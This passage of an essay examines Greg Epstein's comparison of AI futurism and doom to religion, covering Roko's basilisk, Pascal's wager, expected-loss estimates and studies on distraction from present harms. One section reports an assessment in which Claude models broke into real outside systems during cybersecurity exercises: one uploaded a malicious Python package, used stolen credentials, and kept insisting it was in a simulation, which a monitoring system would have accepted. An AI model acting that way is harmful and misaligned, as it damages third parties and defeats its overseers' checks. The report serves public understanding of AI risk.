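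Epstein accepts that technology has brought a good deal of progress. His friend Steven Pinker, the psychologist, argues that life has improved enormously, and Epstein told Hendrix that he would not fully want to return to any earlier period. But he also said that a rise can come before a fall, as it does on a roller coaster.

Ray Kurzweil's hope of escaping death is the closest match to salvation, because the believer personally expects to benefit. Kurzweil takes about 200 pills a day to stay alive until he can upload his mind. By Epstein's account, Kurzweil also says that the singularity will make life meaningful. Epstein asked him whether this implied that life had lacked meaning until now, contradicting the whole history of religion and philosophy. Kurzweil thought about it and conceded that maybe life had been "somewhat meaningful".

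Epstein complains that Kurzweil always places the singularity just far enough away that nobody can check his progress. This is unfair, because Kurzweil gives dates. He predicts artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a human in all areas, by 2029, which is only three years away. Epstein also repeats a secondhand story from Blake Lemoine, the engineer who lost his job at Google after claiming that one of its chatbots was sentient. Lemoine told him that Kurzweil designed Google's Gemini to resurrect Kurzweil's dead father. The podcast host Daniel Barcay made the more modest claim that Kurzweil has long talked about recreating his father from the father's writings.

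An exchange on Super Data Science shows how Epstein arrives at some of these parallels. The host, Jon Krohn, said AI might gradually become far more intelligent than people, and that people might then let it govern. He hoped this would be good for most of them. Epstein, who said he was paraphrasing "very loosely", described this as a slow rapture in which the good rise and an all-seeing technology deals out justice to everyone else. Krohn hadn't mentioned judgment or who deserved what. He replied that AI would probably go on helping some people and hurting others, as technology does today, and asked whether that made him a tech agnostic. Epstein said some of it did.

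### An AI church and Roko's basilisk

Some of Epstein's cases look much more literal. Anthony Levandowski told the US tax authorities that his church, Way of the Future, would devote itself to the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He told Wired in 2017 that there was no better word than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In November 2023 he announced its return and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

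Levandowski himself called it a church, so the resemblance to religion needs no argument. Its importance is harder to establish. The membership figure, a couple of thousand people, is his own, and Epstein tried for three years to get a comment from him without success. That figure is also very small compared with the billions of people in Epstein's world religion.

Lincoln Cannon offers better evidence of sincere belief. He is a leading thinker among Mormon transhumanists, who combine their Christianity with the hope of transcending human limits through technology. He told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. Cannon also said he disagrees with Kurzweil, who he thinks would say that God doesn't exist yet.

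Epstein then presents Roko's basilisk as a larger and more influential attempt to build a community of belief around fear of an AI god. A user called Roko proposed it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He imagined a powerful and benevolent AI that would have done more good if people had built it sooner. The AI couldn't change the past, but if people could predict its behavior well enough, it might gain from being the kind of AI that punishes anyone who foresaw it and failed to help, because the prediction alone would frighten them into helping now. The idea is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because anyone who reads the argument has foreseen the AI and so becomes a possible target.

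Epstein dates the episode to 2011, but the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* quotes the original post from July 2010. He may have used the date of the name, which another user coined in early 2011, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*.

Epstein's more serious mistake is to reverse Roko's argument. Roko thought the threat of torture was a reason never to build this kind of AI, and he wasn't recruiting anyone. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, quotes him as being "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He was criticizing a proposal by the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, to give a future AI an idealized version of humanity's values.

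Few people on LessWrong seem to have believed Roko. Commenters objected that once the AI existed, torturing people for their past choices would waste resources and achieve nothing. Gwern, a well-known user, reported that only a few members took the idea very seriously, though Roko said one person at Yudkowsky's institute had suffered terrible nightmares. These accounts come from within the community, but the Alignment Forum page notes that outside critics have offered no evidence of widespread belief beyond Yudkowsky's ban on the topic.

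Yudkowsky soon deleted the post. In an angry comment, he said that it could give people nightmares and give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He later explained that he had thought Roko's scenario obviously wrong but feared that someone might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He was also shocked that Roko would publish an idea that Roko himself believed could get readers tortured. The angry comment suggests that Yudkowsky took the general mechanism more seriously than most people would, but he treated the idea as a hazard and told readers to ignore any such blackmail. The ban lasted several years and backfired, because outsiders took it as proof that LessWrong believed in the basilisk, while its members couldn't discuss the matter on their own site.

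The argument has a religious structure, whether or not anyone believed it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly paper, treats it as a form of implicit religion and connects it with Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. A respondent quoted in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* called the basilisk a "Rational Devil" to set against superintelligent AI's "Rational Messiah", and also "silly and mildly off-putting". The basilisk resembles hell much more closely than extinction does, since it singles out people who heard the message and did nothing. But the pattern is awkward for Epstein, because his closest matches to religion have few believers, while the warnings and promises that influence large sums of money include no god who judges people.

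### The apocalypse in Detroit

Epstein's chapter on the end of the world, "Apocalypse(s)", is about surveillance in Detroit. His guide there was Chris Gilliard, a privacy researcher known online for comparing tech leaders to comic-book supervillains. Together they interviewed Jim Starlin, the comics artist who created the Marvel villain Thanos. The name comes from Thanatos, the term Epstein uses for Sigmund Freud's idea of an instinct toward death and destruction. Epstein suggests that followers of the tech religion should ask whether they have such an instinct.

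The cameras Gilliard showed Epstein belong to a program that Epstein called the Green Light Project when he spoke to Hendrix. Epstein connected it with the white families who left Detroit for the suburbs after the uprisings of the 1960s. He said suburbanites can now come back to shop or watch a game and then go home, while nobody improves the city for the people who live there. He didn't give Hendrix any crime figures or say what residents in general think of the cameras, and some of them may want the protection. Epstein asked Gilliard whether Detroit was a preview of what other places could expect, and mentioned the activists who have disappeared in Hong Kong. Gilliard answered with his remark about an apocalypse already here but unevenly distributed.

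Gilliard uses "apocalypse" to describe something unevenly distributed, which some people live under while others hardly notice it. The word can't mean human extinction here, because that would affect everyone. His usage is closer to the original Greek word, which, as Epstein told Super Data Science, means revelation. Epstein has since also applied the word to politics. After Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024, he told Hendrix that the country had just seen "a little bit more redistribution of the apocalypse".

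## Does a likeness to religion show that warnings about AI are wrong?

Someone who compares AI doom to hell may be claiming that the belief resembles a religious one, that it serves the people who preach it, or that it is false. Epstein offers plenty of evidence for the resemblance and some for the self-interest, but neither makes the belief false. Whether AI could kill everyone depends on what future systems will be able to do, what they will try to do and whether people can stop them.

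The philosopher Émile Torres, who left evangelical Christianity and later transhumanism, calls Silicon Valley's futurism a secular religion but still fears the danger from AI. Torres told Religion News Service, for *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), that even the best outcome of the race to build AI would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

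Epstein doesn't infer from the likeness to religion that the warnings are false either, at least when he is careful. He told Hendrix that he doesn't know which tech prophecies will come true, and he accepts that tech might cause a real apocalypse. That is an important concession, because someone who thinks an apocalypse might happen can't dismiss it the way an atheist who is sure there is no hell can dismiss hell. They have to ask how likely it is, and they can't work that out from the comparison with religion.

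### What the likeness and the motives can support

A critic could instead argue that prophets have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, so a new prediction deserves a low starting probability. This is reasonable up to a point, but the record could never contain a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. The starting probability also depends on which forecasts are counted. Past warnings about new technology include those of the physicists who correctly said in the early 1940s that one bomb could destroy a city. Warnings about AI bear some resemblance to both religious prophecies and earlier warnings about technology, and only the technical arguments can show which comparison is the better guide.

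The likeness does give a reason to discount the popularity of AI doom. If Epstein is right that people evolved to respond to stories of heaven and hell, the number of people who find AI doom gripping is weak evidence for it. A single godlike machine that arrives suddenly fits the religious pattern and is easier to imagine and retell than a gradual loss of control to thousands of ordinary systems, so it may get more attention than it deserves.

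It is harder to decide how much motives should count. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, recalls the engineer Roger Boisjoly, who warned his managers about the seals on the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets six months before the seals failed. The day before the launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for a delay. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, the managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Price concludes that people with a stake in going ahead will often attack the person giving the warning, and that decision-makers should ignore these attacks unless they bear on how credible the advice is.

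He applies the lesson to a 2023 editorial in Nature, which dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering and suggested that such talk helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. He also mentions a Washington Post article from the same year, in which critics said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

The AI case is messier than Challenger because some of the people giving the warnings run the companies that would profit. Their motives affect their credibility, so Epstein is right to ask what they stand to gain. But the same question applies to everyone, including an investor who calls the danger imaginary and has money at stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, meanwhile, wants the companies to shut down their AI research, which would leave them with nothing to sell. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, yet the danger of fire is real. A suspicious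 motive is a reason to look for a second opinion and better evidence, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false.

### Pascal's wager and a 10% risk

Pascal's wager is the religious argument that critics most often compare with the case for worrying about AI. Both involve multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. But a rough calculation shows that the numbers work very differently in the two arguments.

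| Argument | Probability | What is at stake | Expected loss | Expected loss if the probability is 1,000 times lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pascal's wager | 1 in a trillion | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| AI kills everyone alive | 5% | 8 billion lives | 400 million lives | 400,000 lives |
| AI prevents a vast future | 1 in a trillion | 10³⁸ potential lives | 10²⁶ lives | 10²³ lives |

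The 5% in the table is half of Ord's 10%, assuming the other half covers catastrophes that people survive. If the full 10% were a risk of extinction, the expected loss would double to 800 million.

In Pascal's case, evidence makes no difference unless it brings the probability down to exactly zero. A believer and a near-total skeptic get the same infinite answer, and so does anyone who bets on a rival god. In the second row, showing that the estimate is 1,000 times too high changes the answer a great deal. The loss falls to 400,000 lives, or about 4,000 a year over a century, far fewer than die on the roads. The argument in this row also doesn't depend on an infinite reward or on counting people not yet born.

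The analogy does hold for the last row. Once the stakes include Bostrom's 10³⁸ potential minds, even a one-in-a-trillion chance outweighs everyone alive, and evidence again hardly matters. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan says that longtermist philosophers generally treat it as a paradox to solve, and that hardly anyone reorganizes their life around a one-in-a-billion risk. Price also thinks the objection doesn't apply to the AI debate, because the probabilities people claim are far larger. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to something like extinction at 5%.

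Epstein could fairly reply that these are opinions, and that religions have experts too. Nobody can measure how often AI destroys civilizations, but experts often have to judge risks without good statistics. According to Price, NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 shuttle launches, while NASA engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the real risk was about one in 100. The shuttle program lost two of its 135 flights.

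Price's own principle is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. As a crude ceiling for a risk to the whole species, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A 10% risk is a million times higher. The comparison is loose, because airlines repeat their flights and humanity may get only one attempt at superintelligence. The principle also supports only taking a small risk of a terrible outcome seriously. It doesn't help people judge whether a particular policy would reduce the risk, or what to give up for it.

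### Epstein's doubts and the AI of 2026

On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in November 2024, Epstein granted that a chatbot able to pass the Turing test is "pretty cool", but he didn't think there was "sufficient evidence" that AI would transform everything. So he put much of the talk about transformation in the category of myth or religion. This is a better argument than one from resemblance to religion because it starts from the evidence, but it also means he has to reconsider when the evidence changes.

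His hosts, Aza Raskin and Daniel Barcay, neither of whom promotes the AI industry, already thought in 2024 that he was too dismissive of what AI can do. Barcay told him that it is hard to call a claim distorted just because it is grand. He said the people who talk about building a god might be right about its power, in which case the language could do harm by hiding how much depends on good design. After the interview, Raskin said it was useful to distinguish a technology whose scope really is grand from one that people are being grandiose about. He expects AI to change society more than social media did.

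Events since then have favored the hosts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. OpenAI had solved another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, in September. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that another problem on the Millennium list, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by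 the end of the year.

Yudkowsky called the proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He was referring to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. The danger in that story comes from how the machine pursues its goal. Claude helped prove the theorem without doing anything similar, though Bostrom's machine also had powers that Claude lacks. Williams adds that the ability may not carry over to much beyond mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest math problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is strong evidence against low expectations of AI, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on what AI systems aim at and what they can do outside mathematics.

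Evidence on how AI systems pursue their goals comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

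Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehavior this severe. One of its new monitoring systems would also have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

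These incidents support only part of the case for worrying about extinction. A capable system did serious damage while pursuing an assigned task, and its makers hadn't foreseen it. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. To kill everyone, AI systems would have to be much more powerful and much harder to stop.

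Epstein's question about motives is worth asking here. Anthropic has a reason to play the incidents down, because it sells Claude, and a reason to stress them, because it advocates a slower pace for frontier AI. But it published the transcript of the worst incident and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Outsiders can therefore check at least some of Anthropic's account, unlike a preacher's claims about hell.

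### Do predictions of doom distract from present harms?

When Barcay asked Epstein whether he feared that people were getting carried away or that they might be right, Epstein said instead that the real problem is a fixation on the long-term future, which takes attention from problems people could address now. His example was data centers that use perhaps 20% of the water in an area near Mexico City where farmers are running short. This criticism could be correct even if all the predictions about AI came true.

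Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and serious those outcomes were.

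The doom headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the first experiment, people who had read about doom rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

One result gives Epstein's view some support. In the second experiment, the doom headlines lowered participants' ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the drop was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Overall, the studies are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs.

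Hoes and Gilardi's results are weaker evidence about Epstein's own claim. Reading five headlines is little exposure compared with years of news and marketing. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly without giving anything up, whereas a legislature or foundation has limited time and money. And Epstein complained about hope as well as fear. He told his hosts that AI distracts people with a "future magic hope", while Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract them.

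The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In those areas, it is hard to separate cause from coincidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT itself caused the investment boom, which then made more people worry about extinction. It still accepts that executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

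Epstein thinks longtermists dismiss problems such as climate change. Brennan points out that Ord gives climate change a one in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction, which makes it more important to someone who cares about the far future. Longtermists give AI priority because they think it is even more dangerous, so Brennan sees the dispute as mostly a factual one about the size of the two risks.

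### TESCREAL and other versions of the comparison

Epstein is one of several current writers who read AI futurism as religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that popular writing by robotics and AI researchers repeats the hopes of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, including escape from the body into a perfect world. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a more political version of the argument. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping hopes that technology will remake human beings and carry minds into space. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong.

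Torres and Gebru argue that this bundle drives the race to build human-level AI and carries attitudes inherited from eugenics. Torres sees the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists as a family dispute. Epstein agreed in an interview with Religion News Service. He compared the two camps to sects, each so confident about AI that its view "justifies almost anything". Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told the same reporter that the TESCREAL thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out parts of the history of AI that don't fit it.

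Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, accepts part of the thesis. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will get strange quickly, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should elect their leaders. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some of these assumptions as if they held all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

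No effective altruist or AI safety researcher seems to have published a direct reply to *Tech Agnostic*. Brennan's essay comes closest, though it responds to Torres, who says that atheists invented TESCREAL because their lives lacked the meaning and hope that religion provides. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. This answer fits Epstein better than Torres, because Epstein is a humanist chaplain and can hardly disagree with it. If shared hope for a better world is enough to make a movement religious, his own humanism is a religion too, and he doesn't think that makes it false.

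Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, makes the comparison without meaning it as an accusation. She told Louis Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that "religion" shouldn't be a dirty word, and that people who refuse to apply it to AI miss a chance to reflect on themselves and to learn from a very long conversation about the same questions.

Others use religious language to attack people who warn about AI. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and the man police arrested had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and said that only law can prevent extinction. Andreessen, Epstein's main example of a tech preacher, wrote the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence.
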